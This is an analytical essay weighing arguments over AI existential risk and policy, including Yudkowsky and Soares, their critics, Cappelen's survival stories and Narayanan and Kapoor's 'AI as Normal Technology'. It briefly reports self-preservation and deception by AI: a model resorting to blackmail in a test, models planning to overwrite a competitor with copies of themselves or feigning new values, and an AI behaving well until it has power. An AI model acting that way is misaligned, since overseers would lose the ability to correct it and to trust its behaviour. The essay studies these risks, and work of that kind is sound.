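Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think we may be unable to predict even the outcome. They reject the chess reply because we can find out what an AI wants only by working out what it will do. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze. It gets very good at this, and the engineers conclude that it wants to solve mazes. Then it finds some red paint and starts painting the ground, because it had actually learned to like red floors.

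Alfonseca and colleagues argue mathematically that no test can determine, for every AI, whether it will hurt people. Nobody can write a program that correctly determines, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But someone could build an AI that runs a program and starts hurting people if the program stops. A test that worked on every AI would have to determine whether any such program stops, which is impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, no test can determine, for every program, whether it is a working calculator, and yet people make reliable calculators.

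They offer their own argument instead. No intelligent being can be certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If there were a simple method for predicting an AI's decisions, the AI could use it to know its own decisions in advance. So there is no such method.

This claim seems too strong. A woman planning a dinner party knows that she won't poison her guests, even if she doesn't yet know what she will cook. Similarly, a safety test would only need to predict whether an AI will avoid causing harm, and it could be useful without being certain.

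Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that if they are right, highly intelligent AI is "intrinsically unsafe". They seem to mean that nobody could vouch for its safety, which follows from their premises but leaves open how great the danger is. If they meant that disaster is likely, they would be predicting something they have said nobody can predict.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the dangers of AI, uses this story to caution people who are sure that superintelligence is impossible.

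Scott Alexander liked the story until he noticed that it resembled the coffee argument he was mocking. Both rely on a single example that the speaker picked because it fits. People have also said that perpetual motion machines are impossible, and they were right. Nobody has counted how often experts are right when they call something impossible.

Alexander considers whether the story might at least teach humility. One counterexample refutes a claim of absolute certainty, but hardly anyone makes that claim. Humility also isn't always warranted. If you are confident that you won't win the lottery, hearing about somebody who did shouldn't make you less confident.

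The story does strengthen the objection to Deutsch based on nuclear power, which was that seeing no sign of a technology is weak evidence that it is far off. Few people were better placed than Rutherford to see a route to nuclear power, and he saw none the day before somebody found one. This counts against a sceptic whose only reason for ignoring AI is that leading researchers don't know how to make it superintelligent.

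Rutherford's mistake doesn't show how much to trust experts who call a technology impossible, though. It is compatible with such experts being right 95% of the time or 99.9% of the time, and the remaining risk depends on which is true. Suppose superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if somebody built it. If the experts are right 95% of the time, their verdict leaves a risk of 5% × 20%, or 1%. If they are right 99.9% of the time, the risk is 0.02%.

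Whether the argument undermines itself depends on how much expert opinion A uses it to discount. If A says that experts are hopeless at predicting technology, A can't go on to cite Russell as an expert. A narrower rule, that we should distrust experts who say something can't be done, doesn't apply to most warnings about AI, but it does apply to some. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, hold that an AI's preferences will almost certainly differ from ours "no matter how it was trained". This is very close to saying that something can't be done, and someone might soon find a way to do it, as Szilard did. Anyone who uses the Szilard story against sceptics has to take it seriously when optimists use it against warnings like this one. Russell avoids the charge as long as he is only asking people not to be too sure.

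### What would count as evidence?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no observation could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they would lose money if governments followed Yudkowsky and Soares's advice and stopped AI development.

They want a theory that makes correct predictions about existing AI systems, and they agree that asking to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. They say the book offers parables and an analogy with evolution instead of such a theory. Nobody could have predicted that natural selection would produce animals that enjoy ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as hard to predict from an AI's training what it will want.

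Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so they think it is more like upbringing than evolution. A child who grows up where everyone believes it is wrong to lend money at interest will very probably believe it too. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't show that training works well enough, since upbringing sometimes fails as well.

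The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real AI systems. In one case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and in another the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect this if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was human. They are right that these cases aren't evidence for alien drives over human ones, because a machine that imitates people would do the same things. But a superintelligence as bad as Hitler would still be dangerous. They also argue, more persuasively, that this behaviour is rare.

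Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to apply a double standard. They say that an AI's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly, yet they treat its bad behaviour as good evidence. If chatbots' behaviour is such poor evidence about their motives, then the list of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares give is worthless as evidence too.

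These warnings can be defended, because it can be consistent to learn more from an AI's bad behaviour than from its good behaviour, just as we learn more when a salesman criticises his own product than when he praises it. As an invented example, suppose an AI with good motives behaves well in 99% of tests, and one with bad motives, whose training makes it seem friendly, behaves well in 90%. Good behaviour is then only 1.1 times as probable from the AI with good motives, while bad behaviour is ten times as probable from the one with bad motives.

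But with these numbers, about 24 good results would cancel one bad one if the tests were independent. Millions of people talk to chatbots every day, mostly without trouble. These conversations aren't independent tests, because a flaw in a model's training affects every copy of it, but they must still be some evidence.

Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion that AI systems are hiding their motives to the suspicion that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. We can't rule it out, but it isn't plausible without specific evidence. That is true of coworkers because we have met a great many of them and hardly any were poisoners, but we have no such experience with superintelligent machines.

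### The founders' own forecast

Barnett and colleagues expect engineers to make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing one version after another and fixing the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think this can't work because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could.

Barnett and colleagues answer that there will be a long period when AI systems can't easily be shut down but can't take over the world either, as is true of Microsoft today. During that period, they say, people will be able to observe problems and correct them. They think the most plausible future dangers are those with precedents in today's systems, such as flattering users or cheating on tasks.

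This is also a forecast about machines that nobody has built. The founders support it by saying that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That is real evidence, and more than the book offers for some of its claims. But none of those models could have taken over the world, so their record covers only the period when Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to be able to make corrections.

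Some people who share the book's worries reply that the same complaint applies to optimists. Suppose two engineers agree that a bridge will carry any number of cars but disagree about whether it will collapse under the first heavy lorry. Watching cars cross can't show which of them is right. If the pessimist's theory is untestable for now, so is the optimist's, and it would be odd to reject only one of them for that reason.

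Critics answer that some theories still rule out more than others. Looking outside refutes the theory that the sky is green, but no colour we saw could refute the theory that it might be any colour. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth should also be able to say where it will appear in the sky next month, even if she doesn't know its colour. If she could predict nothing before the impact, people would doubt that she had calculated its path. Similarly, someone who understands AI well enough to be nearly certain of doom should be able to predict something unusual about the systems that come before it.

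Yudkowsky's defenders say that an ending can be easier to predict than the events leading up to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. The example is fair, but physicists know the half-life because they have observed huge numbers of such atoms.

If two theories give the same probability to everything people have seen so far, the likelihood ratio is 1, so those observations can't favor either theory. A theory isn't less likely to be true just because nobody can test it yet. But if someone started at even odds between a theory that predicts doom and one that doesn't, and is now 95% sure of doom, the whole increase came from argument and deserves only as much trust as the argument does. The same applies to an optimist who started at even odds and is now 99.9% sure that doom won't happen.

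The complaint about untestability therefore weakens the case for Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty without showing that they are wrong. Barnett and colleagues can make that complaint without undermining themselves, because saying that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't justified their confidence is not a forecast. But Barnett and colleagues also predict that gradual correction will keep working. By their own standard, that prediction has some support for near-future AI systems and much less for a superintelligence.

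### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues defend the warnings by asking sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. They start with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false.

The first premise could be false because the science is too difficult or because humanity bans the research. The second could be false because the AI systems' goals give them no reason to destroy us, or because people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The authors call these four possibilities survival stories. They compare them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes line up, because humanity dies only if all four stories fail.

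To estimate the risk, one asks how likely each story is to save us if the ones before it have failed, and then multiplies the chances of failure. The authors work through several imaginary people's opinions:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The science is too hard | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity bans it | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
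| AI has no reason to destroy us | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| People stop dangerous systems | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Chance of destruction** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **66%** |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because the differences between their estimates multiply. The paper's view is that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5%. To keep the risk down to 5%, even someone who is 80% sure that one of the first two stories will come true needs a 75% chance that one of the others will if those two fail.

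They raise difficulties for each story. A ban would need rival countries to agree, even though each would gain by cheating. Stopping dangerous systems would have to work almost perfectly, because small risks build up over time. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster within 3,000 years would be about 95%.

The 5% estimate covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so it isn't comparable with the forecasts for 2100. A 5% risk spread evenly over 3,000 years would amount to only about 0.12% before 2100, the figure that the sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, but the 5% estimate doesn't show that those sceptics were wrong.

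Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne haven't shown that powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries have conflicting goals but don't usually wipe each other out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries are deterred by what their rivals could do to them, and that people may be unable to deter a much more powerful machine. They also cite tests in which AI models planned to overwrite a competitor with copies of themselves, or pretended to have accepted new values. They add that they argued only for a substantial chance that AI will turn on us, and never claimed to prove that it will.

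### Is the demand fair?

The authors say that their approach "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". Yet in a footnote they decline to discuss how AI would destroy humanity, whether with weapons, a virus or a slow takeover of the economy. Gary Marcus complained that nobody had explained this. It looks unfair to demand that sceptics fully explain how humanity would survive without fully explaining how AI would destroy it.

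The omission is less serious than it looks, because the authors define an "extremely powerful" AI as one with the abilities it would need to threaten humanity's survival. If Marcus doubts that any machine could kill everyone, his doubt falls under the first survival story, which the calculation includes. But the authors argue against that story mostly by discussing whether AI will match or exceed human intelligence. They say much less about whether such an AI could destroy humanity. Readers who share Marcus's doubt therefore have reason to give the first story more weight than the authors' objections suggest.

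A bigger problem is that the method counts every future that isn't on the list as destruction. If the couple with the new kitchen try to list every way it could be finished on time and treat everything else as lateness, forgetting one will make them overestimate the chance of lateness. They will underestimate it if they instead list the ways it could be late and forget one. Dung makes this point in a commentary on the paper and recommends listing both survival stories, which give an upper limit on the risk, and stories of destruction, which give a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the estimates contain a mistake.

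In Dung's example of a neglected story, many powerful AI systems, perhaps none of them friendly, prevent one another from taking over. If this had a 50% chance of saving humanity when the other four stories failed, the moderate optimist's risk estimate would drop from 6.25% to about 3.1%, below the paper's 5%.

The 6.25% means little by itself, because it depends on the number of stories. Giving every story a 50% chance yields 12.5% with three stories and about 0.1% with ten. As with Alexander's alien starship, people could make the risk as small as they liked by thinking of more possibilities. The figures are useful only if there is a reason for each one.

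In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that they have given an upper limit, and they are happy to add Dung's story as a fifth. They doubt that the overestimate is large, because a list of the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels, will rarely leave out the real one. But people know from experience why guests miss parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence, so there is less reason to think that their list is nearly complete.

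The authors also remark that survival stories may be just as speculative as stories of destruction. If so, that is a reason to distrust their 5% estimate too, because they reached it by judging survival stories.

Their method works better as an internal critique. Another commentator, Vredenburgh, describes it as shifting the burden of proof onto people who are confident of survival. It is fair to ask those people for their reasons. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.01% must think at least one of these stories is very likely, or know of another, and should be able to say which. A sceptic who says only that the case for doom is unconvincing doesn't have to answer that question. As Dung says, neither side can assume its own view is the default.

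## Recommending a policy while declining to forecast

A sceptic can call the case for doom unconvincing and stop there, but a government has to decide whether to restrict AI. Critics of forecasting often give advice on that decision, and some, but not all, of their advice depends on a forecast they haven't stated.

### The probability behind a decision

Suppose a catastrophe with probability p would cause a loss L, and a measure costing C would remove a fraction f of that risk. Without the measure, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is pL. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − f)pL. On average, the measure is worth its price if

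p > C / (fL)

If a measure costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000, it breaks even when that risk is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. A minister who accepts these figures but says the measure isn't worth the money is treating the risk as below 1%, while insisting that nobody can know what it is.

The minister can also dispute the figures. If the measure would take away people's freedom, its cost may be 20 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 20%. That is a disagreement about values. If the measure would remove only a thousandth of the risk, it would not be worth its cost however high the risk was. This second objection requires a forecast of the measure's effect, but not of how dangerous AI is.

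In this formula, p is the chance of catastrophe if the government doesn't adopt the measure, so a minister can't simply copy it from a survey. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, illustrates the problem with an asteroid. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect it, they would put the risk of impact at about zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. The reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI because nobody can say what "no mitigation" would mean when companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A government considering a licensing law only needs to compare the future with that law and the future without it.

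The minister could also avoid comparing averages. One alternative is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without the measure and 1,001 with it, because the catastrophe may happen anyway, so the minister would reject the measure under this rule. Another is to minimize the largest possible regret. Skipping the measure could lead to a loss 999 greater than adopting it would have, while adopting it could add at most 1 to the loss, so the minister would adopt it. Neither rule uses probabilities, so the second would favor the measure even if the danger had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening. To avoid that, its users have to decide which dangers are likely enough to consider, which requires a rough forecast.

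### Englander's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor told governments to reject restrictions on AI development because "not only are such policies unnecessary, they are likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Both claims are forecasts, even the first, because a restriction is unnecessary only if AI will be safe enough without it.

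Aryeh Englander objected in the comments on AI as Normal Technology that uncertainty also weakens the essay's case against restrictions. If forecasts about AI are as unreliable as the essay argues, its authors can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk, so it isn't clear that governments should avoid them. Englander added that it isn't clear governments should impose them either.

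The essay already contained two answers, and the first is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops a company from releasing a model openly, it harms the company and the people who would have used the model, and officials owe them an explanation. A forecaster's hunch doesn't count as an explanation, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the restriction. Companies are free to use such forecasts in their own decisions, and governments need less justification for milder steps, such as preparing for economic disruption.

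A government doesn't need a forecast to decline to restrict AI. It can decide that the reasons for restriction aren't good enough without holding that AI is safe, just as a jury can acquit a man because the prosecution hasn't proved its case without holding that he is innocent.

American law imposes a similar burden. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine proposals to license AI models and classify AI research. They think advanced AI may pose unprecedented catastrophic risks, but find that the Constitution significantly constrains what the government can do about them.

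How heavy the burden should be is harder to settle without forecasting. Courts demand more proof before sending someone to prison than before awarding damages, and health officials quarantine travellers who are probably not infected. If waiting for proof could be fatal, the standard for ordinary regulation may be too strict, and whether it could be fatal is a question about the future. The principle can also support the other side. Reasonable people reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, and they will suffer if it turns out to be unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the principle restrains governments, not companies. But governments already stop people from keeping dynamite at home, because the neighbours haven't agreed to the risk.

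The essay's second answer is that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and whose other benefits exceed their cost even if the risk is negligible. If better computer security for hospitals costs 1 and prevents 2 in losses from ordinary theft, C is −1, so the threshold is below zero and the measure is worth having whatever p is. Recommending it requires predicting that the security will work, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

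Englander was happy with such policies but asked whether they shouldn't also be the right ones if the risk is high. Suppose a government can adopt only one of two measures. The first costs nothing overall and cuts the risk by a tenth, and the second costs 20 and cuts it by half. If the loss would be 1,000, the second is better when the risk is above 5%. A government that prefers the first because it helps at any level of risk is acting as if the risk were below 5%, unless it rules out the second as illegitimate.

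| Claim in the essay | Forecast it needs |
|---|---|
| Published risk figures are too unreliable for policy | none |
| Restrictions need reasons that the public can accept | none, until someone sets the standard of proof |
| Governments should adopt measures that help even if the risk is negligible | that the measures will work |
| Restrictions are unnecessary | that AI will be safe enough without them |
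| Restrictions are likely to increase existential risk | that they will do more harm than good |

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the kind of calculation behind the threshold. If someone counts extinction as the loss of everyone who might have lived in the future, L becomes so large that almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. They are right that the formula leads to absurd conclusions when L has no limit. But a 1% chance of losing the eight billion people now alive is not a Pascalian risk, and people routinely pay to avoid much smaller risks.

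Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to find 1% comforting either. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue later that restrictions would backfire. They did so in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep control of AI, and that its effects on the economy and society will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important.

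Their reason is that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. Electric generators ran for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

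This is good evidence that AI will change most workplaces gradually, but weaker evidence about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast the "median outcome" and say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but a median implies a probability, since it means events are as likely to move faster as slower. Someone could accept their median and still see a 10% chance that AI will escape human control within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond the median when they reject "fast takeoff" (a sudden, very large increase in AI's abilities) and conclude that there is no need to look further ahead.

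They also use past technologies as a reference class, although they argued in 2024 that extinction by AI has no reference class. These positions are consistent, because a builder's record can show how late a kitchen will be without showing whether the house will burn down. But by the same reasoning, the history of electricity can't show that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that organisations test a system before trusting it. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. But an AI that behaved well until it had enough power would pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deception an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help people detect it. That is a forecast that detection will keep up with deception, and the history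 of factories doesn't support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. A speculative risk can therefore be large enough to act on. They do want action to reduce uncertainty, and they make this a main goal of policy, to be pursued through research, monitoring and the reporting of failures.

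### Resilience and restriction

Their main recommendation is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They sort the policies that would build it into four groups, three of which would help whatever AI turns out to be like. The policies in those three groups include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early-warning systems and shielding whistleblowers.

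The fourth group promotes competition and the open release of models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously for now while preparing to change course. Like the case for a restriction, that advice depends on a probability. If a policy brings a gain G when AI is a normal technology and a harm H when it isn't, the policy is worthwhile only if the chance that AI isn't normal is below G/(G + H). If the harm would be 99 times the gain, that chance has to be below 1%.

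*AI as Normal Technology* rejects nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep control. If everyone depended on a few models, one flaw could affect them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions would also deprive defenders of tools that determined attackers could build for themselves. These are reasons to think f is small or negative, and they give the forecast about restrictions some of the support it lacked in 2024.

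Narayanan and Kapoor still don't show that restrictions would raise *existential* risk. They accept that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence. Suppose a restriction cut that danger by 20% and raised the danger of every other AI catastrophe by 10%. The total would rise only if the other catastrophes were more than twice as likely as the one involving superintelligence. To show that they are, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to compare two probabilities that they think nobody can estimate.

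They do argue that restrictions would make superintelligence more dangerous. A developer responsible for preventing all misuse might give its AI more independence and more access to private data, so that it could judge which requests were malicious. That may be true, but the added danger would have to outweigh the containment they concede restrictions would provide.

### How the forecast has fared

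By the spring of 2026 the economic forecast looked sound. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the essay's view of the labour market. Growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

Adoption has been fast, measured by the share of people using generative AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that nearly 53% of people were using it within three years, and that it spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this kind of figure, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Stanford HAI also reports productivity gains of 26% in software development and about 15% in customer support, with smaller gains in work that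 requires deeper reasoning.

One year is a weak test of a forecast about decades. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy suddenly in 2029 would also expect fairly ordinary employment figures in 2026, so those figures barely favour either view. Narayanan and Kapoor have been careful about this themselves. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that a single product was a strange reason for newly persuaded readers to have changed their minds.

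The essay also made two predictions that people can check sooner. It said that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that events have refuted these predictions or soon will. If AI becomes much better than trained humans at either task, that will weaken the essay's claim that humans are already close to the limit of what is possible at these tasks.

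Thompson was less persuaded about danger, and thought AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They pointed out that their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. They expected schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and accepted that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help temporarily. But they argued that the benefit could last only months, because openly available models were only months behind the best.

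They also refined the burden of proof by requiring a stronger justification for an intervention that responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, falls on people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. As a warning, they cited the American government's attempts to control encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

They openly acknowledge a practical weakness in their preference for resilience. It requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the federal government does badly, and its efforts so far have been underwhelming. The fair comparison is therefore between restrictions and resilience as governments would actually implement them. If resilience will take longer to build, a few months' delay from restrictions is more valuable.

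Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have stated more clearly what could overturn their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. The forecast is therefore conditional, and how reassuring it is depends on how likely the discontinuity is. Erdil, who expects slower progress than many, puts the chance of an explosion driven by self-improving AI before 2029 at around 20%.

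In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure, among other things, whether AI can do open-ended research. In its first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The three founders see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended research and on tasks whose answers a computer can check, where it has advanced very quickly. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models, which could publicly show their view to be wrong.

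### The forecast inside a pause

People who want to pause AI development sometimes argue from ignorance too. They say nobody knows what a more powerful system would do, so developers should stop until somebody does. This argument can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely, because p only has to exceed the threshold, but it still requires a forecast that pausing would lower the risk.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers would use the pause well and halve the risk, a 20% chance that less careful developers would take the lead and raise it by half, and otherwise no change. Then f, the expected fractional reduction in risk, is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.05. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the loss from the delay, the pause is worthwhile when p, the probability of catastrophe without a pause, is above 2%. If the two probabilities are swapped, f is −0.05, and the pause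 does harm at any p and more harm the higher p is. Showing that AI is very dangerous is therefore not enough to show that a pause would help.

The timing of a pause matters as well. Patel gave the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo the subtitle "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If that is right, a later pause might achieve more. Both that claim and the reply that a later pause would come too late are forecasts about politics.

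A general rule of caution can't settle the matter. "Do nothing that might cause a catastrophe" forbids going ahead, but it also forbids pausing if a pause might put reckless developers in front. Supporters of a pause can instead argue about who bears the burden of proof. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and AI companies could face the same requirement. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, this requirement isn't a forecast, but the two put the burden on opposite sides. Choosing between them requires judging whether a mistaken ban or a mistaken release would be worse, and how likely each mistake is.

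Justifying preparations to act later requires a more modest forecast than justifying a pause now. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building the capacity to govern AI that could change the world as much as farming or industry did. Its stated assumptions include a "real possibility" of such AI within ten years and profound uncertainty about what that AI could do. These assumptions are compatible, because a person can think that something may well arrive without knowing what it will be like. *Radical Optionality* doesn't defend the ten-year assumption, but readers who doubt it can see what they are being asked to accept.
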